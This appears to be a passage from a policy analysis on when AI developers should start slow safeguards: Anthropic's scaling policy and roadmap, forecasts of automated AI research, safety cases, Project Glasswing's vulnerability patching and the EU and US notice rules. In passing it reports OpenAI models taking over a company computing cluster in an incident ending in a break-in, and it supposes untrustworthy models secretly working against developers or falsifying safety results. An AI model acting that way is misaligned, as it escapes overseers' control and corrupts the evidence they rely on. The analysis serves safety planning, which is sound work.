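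However, a finished data centre protects models only once a developer moves them in. Nevo expects competition to discourage developers from doing so, and companies bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model to exploit during a war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. When Nevo reviewed company plans, Google DeepMind's plan called for only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

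### From a promise to stop to a list of goals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to have safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, or to pause. After the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the next level of security would have meant protecting model weights from state-backed thieves.

Anthropic had already narrowed the security requirement for ASL-3. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. A developer whose safeguard is late can meet the deadline by redefining the safeguard, and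 outsiders may then find it hard to tell whether the original aim was excessive or the developer had run out of time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and close monitoring of its AI development. Security at roughly SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps this division.

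According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's old policy began with strict requirements that it could relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker requirements, which Anthropic will strengthen if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and in April it clarified that it was still free to pause.

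Version 3.0 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" but promises to publicly grade its own progress.

### Which security goals Anthropic met

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives earlier versions of the roadmap, so readers can follow each goal from February to October. The table covers the goals most relevant to theft or tampering.

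| Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects announced on April 2 |
| List what an extremely secure research environment needs, and analyse its cost and timing | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic |
| Build a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights | September 30, 2026 | Met, according to Anthropic |
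| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Still open, and expanded to cover data centres |

Anthropic missed none of these dates outright, but it postponed the analysis of the secure environment ten days before it was due. It wanted to put the resources into the general security improvements, which it thought would reduce risk more, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

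The delay lasted four and a half months and affected the goal most directly about lead time. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments, listed the controls the environments would need and begun using some of them. It also planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon, so it had become less pessimistic, at least about that use. Research is harder to isolate because it needs more flexible access.

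"Broadly achieved" seems a little generous. Anthropic set out to analyse costs and timelines but mentioned no finished estimate of either in its October statement, where it also acknowledged that the project did not focus on physical security. Anthropic keeps some details of the roadmap private, so its staff may know more.

Anthropic's choice of two projects also left gaps. The February list of candidates included continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs and a study of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. Anthropic chose neither, though both could take a long time to introduce. The prototype that checks answers protects mainly against tampering with a model and would not stop a thief from copying it.

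Anthropic's grades were mixed. It finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, but it retired an alignment goal after acknowledging that it had tested some of its arguments less extensively than intended.

### Dated goals or a threat to stop

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. The old policy helped Anthropic make its models resist jailbreaks because it gave many teams a goal they could reach. But Karnofsky saw no way to protect weights from states within about two years without a pause that might itself last years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away.

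Karnofsky also thought the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company found that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to pause, so people were under pressure to find that it had not. The emphasis on weights may also have drawn attention away from many small fixes that protect against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky expects that if one company stopped alone, its competitors would carry on and the public would not be persuaded. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high. A company that paused without such evidence might look alarmist, and people might take its next warning less seriously.

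Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company is left with "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its decisions, but Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is good. He describes the roadmap as mostly very high level, with some useful details.

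Painter's experience supports the critics on one point. Company leaders tend to see security as separate from their main business until they realize that, under an if-then commitment, it could one day delay new models. They then hire more people to work on it. Karnofsky agrees that the old policy got results but thinks most of them came from having a public goal that the leadership supported. If so, the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews may be enough to get results.

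The postponement in May weakly supports the critics, because Anthropic was able to move the date with few visible consequences, as they had feared. But the old policy would not have prevented the delay, because it set no deadline for starting work on the next security standard.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy allowed exceptions. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding roadmaps or risk reports. They note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

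One of their suggestions is that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. This suits slow safeguards particularly well, because no company can be sure of reaching SL5 by a given date, especially if it needs government help. But a company can promise, for example, to assign 50 engineers to the work this year, and outsiders could check whether it did.

### Whether the roadmap follows a forecast

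The October roadmap from Anthropic (2026) contains one explicit forecast, that AI might automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". The May version from Anthropic (2026) used the same words. Neither version gives a probability for that date or later ones, or a lead time for each safeguard, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate the latest date to start work on each safeguard.

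Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time research automation arrives, but its main list of security improvements is not due until July 1, 2027. If the capability arrives in January 2027, Anthropic could be running its most valuable model for up to six months before it finishes those improvements. Such an early arrival is only a possibility, but strong security is meant to guard against risks of this kind.

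In May, Anthropic gave priority to general security improvements, partly because it doubted that isolated networks could be ready before powerful AI. Smith's rule supports this choice if the improvements prevent more harm per month of the security team's time than isolated networks would. But the danger will continue after powerful AI arrives, so isolated networks would still be useful if they came late. Anthropic should therefore delay work on them only where it needs the same people for general improvements. In the meantime, it can order specialised hardware and negotiate with builders.

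Choosing goals because they are achievable also tends to exclude the safeguards that take longest to put in place, which most need an early start. The ambitious security projects partly correct for this, but so far they have produced only small prototypes.

If a capability arrives early, the old promise's binding threshold still requires the developer to stop, while the new goals keep their original due dates. If it arrives late, the dated goals will already have got the work started, which a threshold might not do because it sets no start date. A developer could use both by setting dates for starting slow work and stating in advance which activities it will restrict if the capability arrives before that work is finished. The restrictions need not be a full pause. For example, the developer could keep the new model's weights in a small isolated centre and let only a few dozen people use them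 until the larger centre is ready.

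## Automated AI research, the next forecast threshold

The forecast in Anthropic's roadmap is about AI that can do the work of a large research team. Such AI is a special case for scheduling because it could make other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, which would leave a developer less time for every unfinished safeguard. According to IFP, automation could also weaken human oversight of how companies make their models.

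Ranking by current risk gives little warning of this danger. In a February 2026 report, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of help from AI.

### How faster research shortens other deadlines

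Suppose models can now complete hacking tasks that take a person 27 hours and will become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take 432 hours. Suppose also that the safeguard takes 12 months to build. Going from 27 to 432 hours takes four doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models will become dangerous in 14.4 months, so work on the safeguard can wait 2.4 months.

If AI research speeds up and the doubling time halves, the latest start date moves into the past.

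| Doubling time | Danger arrives | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3.6 months | Month 14.4 | Month 2.4 |
| Halves after two doublings, in month 7.2 | Month 10.8 | 1.2 months ago |
| Halves today | Month 7.2 | 4.8 months ago |

If the doubling time halves in month 7.2, the trend will look normal until then. A developer that waited for the trend to change before starting would have 3.6 months to do 12 months of work.

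AI might speed up work on the safeguard too. If that work also goes twice as fast from month 7.2, the developer can still start in month 2.4, as it could without any speed-up, and finish on time. Such a speed-up is more plausible for software than for buildings or staff vetting, so the slowest safeguards would lose the most time.

Nobody knows whether automation will speed up progress this much. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models compress many years of progress into months. IFP thinks automation might only keep the current trend going, for example if useful data run short. Gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, may also not carry over to messier work. But a developer does not have to be convinced of the speed-up to plan for it, because even if there is only a one-in-three chance that the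 doubling time halves in month 7.2, the start-date formula still gives a ready date of month 10.8 for any safeguard whose running cost is less than a third of the harm it prevents.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The most important new evidence came from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

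The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

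The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

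They used several methods, some of which depend on research taste, meaning the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
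| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further acceleration that automation would cause. It gives a later date if the simulated futures must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

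These results agree less than they seem to, because several methods rely on data from Anthropic alone. Lifland and colleagues also warn that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Their central estimate is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8). The same share of METR's lower figure of 1.4 would give only about 1.3 (1.4^0.8).

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, published a more cautious forecast earlier in 2026. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%, and described these guesses as unstable. METR's later assessment of Anthropic might have raised them. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and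 reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August.

The disagreement matters little for the slowest safeguards, because work on them should already have begun under either forecast. For example, a safeguard might have a running cost of 30% of the harm it prevents and take three years to build. On Redwood's forecast, it should be ready around the end of 2028, so work should have begun by about the end of 2025. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, it should be ready sometime in 2027 or earlier, so work should have begun during 2024 or earlier. For a safeguard that takes six months, whether to start now or wait for more than a year depends on which forecast is used.

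### How far the same forecasters have moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described a future in which AI took over its own development during 2027. They considered that the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author called it roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed, which implies about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

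*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, also forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. His median arrival date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo, who expected automation soonest, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than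 three months later, the whole group thought 2027 was likely.

Such changes can ruin a plan based on a median. Suppose that in January 2026 a developer wanted to protect its model weights by the time an automated coder arrived, and the work would take three years. Based on Kokotajlo's median of late 2029, it could have waited until late 2026 to begin. By April the median had moved to mid-2028, which meant the work should have begun in mid-2025.

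A developer that planned in April 2025 for the one-in-five date would have aimed for 2027, which the forecasters now consider the likely year. The start-date formula gives the median only if running a safeguard costs half as much as the harm it prevents. For cheaper safeguards, it gives a date that can be much earlier. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster gave a 25% chance of full automation by mid-2028 and a median of early 2031. A safeguard that costs a quarter as much to run as the harm it prevents would be due in mid-2028, so planning for the median would make it about two and a half years late.

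Early percentiles also change, and the forecasters' ranges may have been too narrow. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. A planner should probably widen the range before choosing a date from it, which would move the early percentiles even earlier. Forecasts have sometimes moved later as well, so a developer should be slow to cancel a three-year project because of one reassuring update.

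### What the published plans would build first

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, divides AI safety work into three periods in *The Checklist* (September 2024). In the first, people prepare safeguards and tests for AI that can do much of their own work. In the second, they use that AI for much of the remaining safety research, while they can still broadly follow what it does. The third begins once AI is far more capable than people.

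Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) describes what a hypothetical responsible developer should do. Until AI significantly speeds up AI research, the developer keeps making its models more capable and spends most of its safety resources on preparation. Clymer's priorities are making others aware of the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and preparing extreme security, which has the longest lead time of the three.

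*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific list, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. The paper sets two thresholds, each with two safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching it.

| Threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI agents automate most research and engineering inside a company | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and assures their safety; tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
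| AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help | The company quickly tells its government about catastrophic risks; security stops well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI itself from taking critical software |

A company reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. In the second threshold, "rapidly" means within about a year, and the capabilities include the ability to kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may never be crossed.

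They say that most of the safeguards need more than two years of preparation, but they give no costs. Two years from the paper's publication in spring 2025 is spring 2027, which may already be too late for the first threshold. Lifland and colleagues point out that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If AI has more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, losing it would be worse than losing half of them, and the company has already crossed the first threshold.

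The tools for detecting misuse of computing power were needed early. According to IFP, OpenAI's models also took over one of the company's own computing clusters in the July 2026 incident that ended in the Hugging Face break-in.

IFP's August 2026 plan, which is for governments as well as companies, responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the ability to "pace" automated research. IFP does not think a slowdown is justified yet, but it wants the government to agree on thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

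Many of IFP's 23 recommendations are about obtaining information. It wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184 for CAISI. CAISI would write guidelines on risk thresholds, human oversight of automated research, and how to divide resources between safety and capability. IFP also proposes hardware testbeds and a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, so that rival companies or countries could check that everyone was keeping an agreement.

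IFP chose measures that would cost little or be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless, so it makes sense to have them ready early. Of these, work on the testbeds and the data centre should probably start first because they need physical construction.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that make them harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear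 plants.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the journalist Bu (卜) described OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also plan to pause every affected run if a newly discovered flaw might invalidate the argument.

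OpenAI was already introducing these rules when it published them, which suggests that the procedures take weeks or months to put in place. It gave no cost figure, though Bu expects longer training cycles and higher compliance costs. The evidence will take longer to produce because it depends on unfinished research on how to tell whether a model would secretly work against its developer.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers that research immature. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether they have simply trained their models to do well on them. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

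Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a more basic objection. If a company must stop only when it cannot argue convincingly that a model is safe, it will stop only when danger is close, and its methods for stopping may work less well than it expected. Westover adds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Commercial pressure would then favour approval, and risky work could be officially cleared on weak arguments. Westover would rather restrict automated research now, for instance by barring companies from using any AI model less than six months old for AI research.

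OpenAI's version partly answers the first objection because it applies to training as well as deployment. It does less to address the theft of research ideas, which could help a rival build a dangerous model even if the original developer never builds one. The second objection is harder to answer, but a company that writes its safety case early can find out that evidence is missing while there is still time to look for it. If it waits until the training run is ready, it will be under pressure to accept whatever evidence it has.

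OpenAI has since suggested that all leading developers use common safety checks at successive levels of capability. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass. Starting with monitoring makes sense because Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor.

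### Whether to leave safety work to later AI

Bowman's and Clymer's plans both rely on AI to do much of the later safety research. The best reason to postpone this work is that AI may soon do in days what now takes people months, and researchers could by then study the dangerous systems directly instead of guessing what they will be like. IFP reports some evidence for the speedup. Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days, about as long as two human researchers did. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the researchers.

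The best reason not to postpone is that AI may speed up capability research first. AI improves fastest at work that computers can check easily, and much capability research consists of writing code and raising test scores. The Anthropic experiment also had a numerical score. Checking whether a model is trustworthy is much harder, and an untrustworthy model might falsify the results. Clymer and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. People need a way to check AI's safety research before they can safely hand that research over.

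Whether safety work can wait for AI's help depends on how much AI speeds it up relative to capability research. Suppose a safety problem would take people 24 months to solve, and a dangerous capability is also 24 months away at today's pace. From month 12, AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, so the capability arrives in month 15. If the safety work starts today, it also finishes in month 15. If it starts in month 12, it takes six months and finishes in month 18, three months late. For the delayed work to finish on time, AI would have to speed up safety research eightfold, twice as much as capability research.

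The developer could also close the gap by pausing capability research for three months. Leaving safety work until later is therefore much more reasonable for a developer that will stop once AI is good enough to help. Westover recognises this argument for security, where it might be best to continue until models can help secure a company's systems and then pause. But competitors and foreign governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and a sudden pause may leave too little time to negotiate one that includes them.

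Some work is risky to postpone even if AI becomes an excellent safety researcher. A developer will need secure buildings to run that AI in, complete records of what it does, and people who understand the training process well enough to notice sabotage. Research with a clear numerical score can wait more safely, because AI is likely to speed it up the most and people can check the answers.

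## Public rules and the head start for defenders

Governments usually cannot decide when a dangerous capability arrives, because private companies in several countries train the models. Governments have more influence over the period between its arrival and its spread, which OpenAI calls a defender's window.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, calls the time before a capability spreads widely an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to make society harder to attack, because they cannot hold back a capability's spread indefinitely. The first developer to reach a given level of performance may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching that performance then falls quickly. Controls would have to cover more people and machines as this happens, and would become less effective.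 The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already urged more work on adaptation to complement restrictions on what models can do.

### How long a buffer lasts

In Toner's account, the buffer starts once it is clear what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it, and ends on the spread date. Governments can therefore lengthen it by delaying a capability's spread or forecasting the capability sooner. Toner supports modest efforts at both.

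Estimates of the head start's length vary because they measure different things. Toner thinks work that needed a top computing cluster often becomes possible on a gaming laptop in only a couple of years. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the usual lag between the best models and openly downloadable ones at about eight months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would match the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model within 6 to 12 months.

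Anthropic announced that model on April 7, 2026. With an eight-month lag, anyone could download a comparable one by early December 2026. A government that began preparing on the day of the announcement would have had about eight months. If it had begun in December 2025, when OpenAI started planning as though each new model might reach its High threshold for hacking, it would have had about twelve.

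The buffer can also end early. A foreign state might steal a model or train a copy on its answers, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking. Toner does not claim that adaptation will always work, particularly if several new dangers arrive within a few years. Her argument covers only misuse by people, not models that act against their developers.

### The EU's duty to estimate timelines

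The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

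Developers who sign must divide serious risks into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. For each risk with tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they can use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require.

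A probability distribution of this kind is the F in the start-date formula. But the Code does not require information on each safeguard's lead time or running cost, so the required information is not enough to calculate a latest start date.

OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 as the public summary that the Code calls for. The framework describes three tiers in each of three areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. It gives no date, range or probability for reaching the next tier in any area.

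This probably does not breach the Code. Developers must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, but they only need to publish a summary and can leave out commercially sensitive details. The AI Office may well have OpenAI's estimates, but the hospitals, utilities and software companies that would have to do most of the preparing cannot see them.

In August, three months after publishing the framework, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, which it defines in almost the same words as the top hacking tier. Outsiders could have checked a public estimate against this result, but without one they cannot tell whether OpenAI had expected it in May.

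Astra's rating put OpenAI at the highest hacking tier on its list. Unless OpenAI adds another, it has no further hacking tier to forecast under the duty, although later models could be considerably more dangerous.

The Code sets no minimum period of notice either. A developer must finalise its first framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and then has five working days to send it to the AI Office. The first estimate could therefore reach regulators about a week before the release. Later estimates should give more notice, because developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and consider the next 12 months. The AI Office could make these estimates more useful by publishing a combined range for all developers, if its confidentiality rules allow that.

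### Project Glasswing's six months

Anthropic gave defenders a head start by limiting who could use its Mythos Preview model. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. Selected organisations could use it to repair their own systems and the open-source software on which others depend. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

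| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation |
| June 2 | About 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, once they met security requirements |
| August 21 | Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product |
| October 6 | Vetted security professionals, in three tiers |

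The August customers received findings from a newer model, Mythos 5, but could not operate it themselves, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The original partners therefore had about four and a half months before this wider group got any help from a Mythos model, and six months before vetted professionals could apply to use one directly.

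By May 22, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. Anthropic expects the full impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

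Nobody outside the project knows how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone. The few published examples are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

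### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Outsiders can follow what happens to open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in it. A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) copied some of the figures for May 22, so outsiders can measure progress.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
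|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches released | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers released 532 patches, or about 99 a month. That left 4,458 reported flaws without a patch. At the same rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

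A single patch doesn't take nearly that long. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average covers only flaws they had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Even so, most of the delay probably comes from reports waiting in a queue. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A developer quoted in Walton's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) described "a seemingly unending deluge of vulnerability reports" from researchers using AI.

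The four-year figure may be too high, because some reports will never lead to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, often at the maintainers' request, and some of those may be false alarms. Other reports describe real flaws that are too minor for anyone to fix. Maintainers may also have released patches that Anthropic has not noticed. On the other hand, users remain exposed after a patch comes out until they install it.

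VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats it. Cornelißen traced the difference to how each side counts. The 217 are flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have released a patch for, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of patching. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about software flaws.

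Other criticisms are harder to answer. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and the 94.2% includes duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports fell between October and November because the company had found that many described the same flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings and found one minor flaw among them. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. Anthropic has since published details of many flaws, but it still withholds details of those whose disclosure period has not ended.

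### Whether fixing the worst flaws first is enough

If a small share of flaws accounts for most of the danger, even a short head start could let defenders prevent most of the harm by fixing those flaws before a capability spreads.

The early results give this argument some support. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic considered serious, or 14%, and 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Earlier reporting of the serious flaws may explain part of the difference, but maintainers seem to have prioritized them.

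How well this works depends on how accurately people can identify the worst flaws. Suppose there are 5,000 flaws, and the worst 500 account for 80% of the expected harm. Suppose maintainers can fix 100 a month and the buffer lasts eight months, so they have time to fix 800.

If maintainers choose flaws to fix at random, they prevent 16% of the harm. If they can identify the 500 worst flaws and start with those, they prevent about 81%. If they work from a list of 1,000 "serious" flaws, half of them wrongly included, they prevent about 66%. Poor ratings therefore reduce the benefit of a head start, but most of it remains.

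The third case is close to the real situation. When outside firms reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they agreed with that rating for 62%. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Better severity ratings would help maintainers about as much as extra time, and AI developers could supply them without delaying any release.

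The harm the patches have prevented is harder to estimate. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, but found evidence of exploitation for only two. Most may have been unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them in time. In June, VulnCheck warned that other researchers would independently find many of the flaws still in Anthropic's queue, and that attackers might find some first. Reporting flaws more slowly, as some maintainers want, would relieve them but leave the flaws unfixed for longer.

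The argument for fixing the worst flaws first also assumes that defenders can fix them. Ee and Kraprayoon note that hardware with a design flaw can remain in use for decades. A few months' notice is enough to prepare a workaround but far too little to replace the hardware.

### Thirty days' notice for the US government

In June 2026 the US president issued an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the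 result is a licensing system in practice.

The government has good reasons to want early access. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests of Mythos had revealed flaws in the government's own secret systems. Early access also lets officials test whether a model is dangerous before anyone else outside the company can use it.

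The government's 30 days' notice is short for repairs, though. If an agency finds a serious flaw on the first day, a patch might take two weeks. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The total is roughly two months, twice the notice period. An agency can protect its own systems faster by disconnecting them or installing an emergency patch, but it cannot do this for the whole country.

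| Measure | Notice | Work to be done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU timeline estimates | No minimum, and possibly about a week for a first framework | Preparing public services and suppliers | Months to years |
| Project Glasswing | Six months before vetted professionals could apply, and 8 to 14 months before many rivals catch up | Patching the open-source flaws already reported | About two weeks for one flaw, but almost four years for the queue |
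| US access before release | Up to 30 days | Patching one serious flaw and letting users install the patch | About two months |

The 30 days are better suited to deciding whether a release should go ahead. They may be too few even for that, since AISI ran out of time for part of its testing of Astra. If officials found a serious problem, the developer might also need more than a month to fix it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

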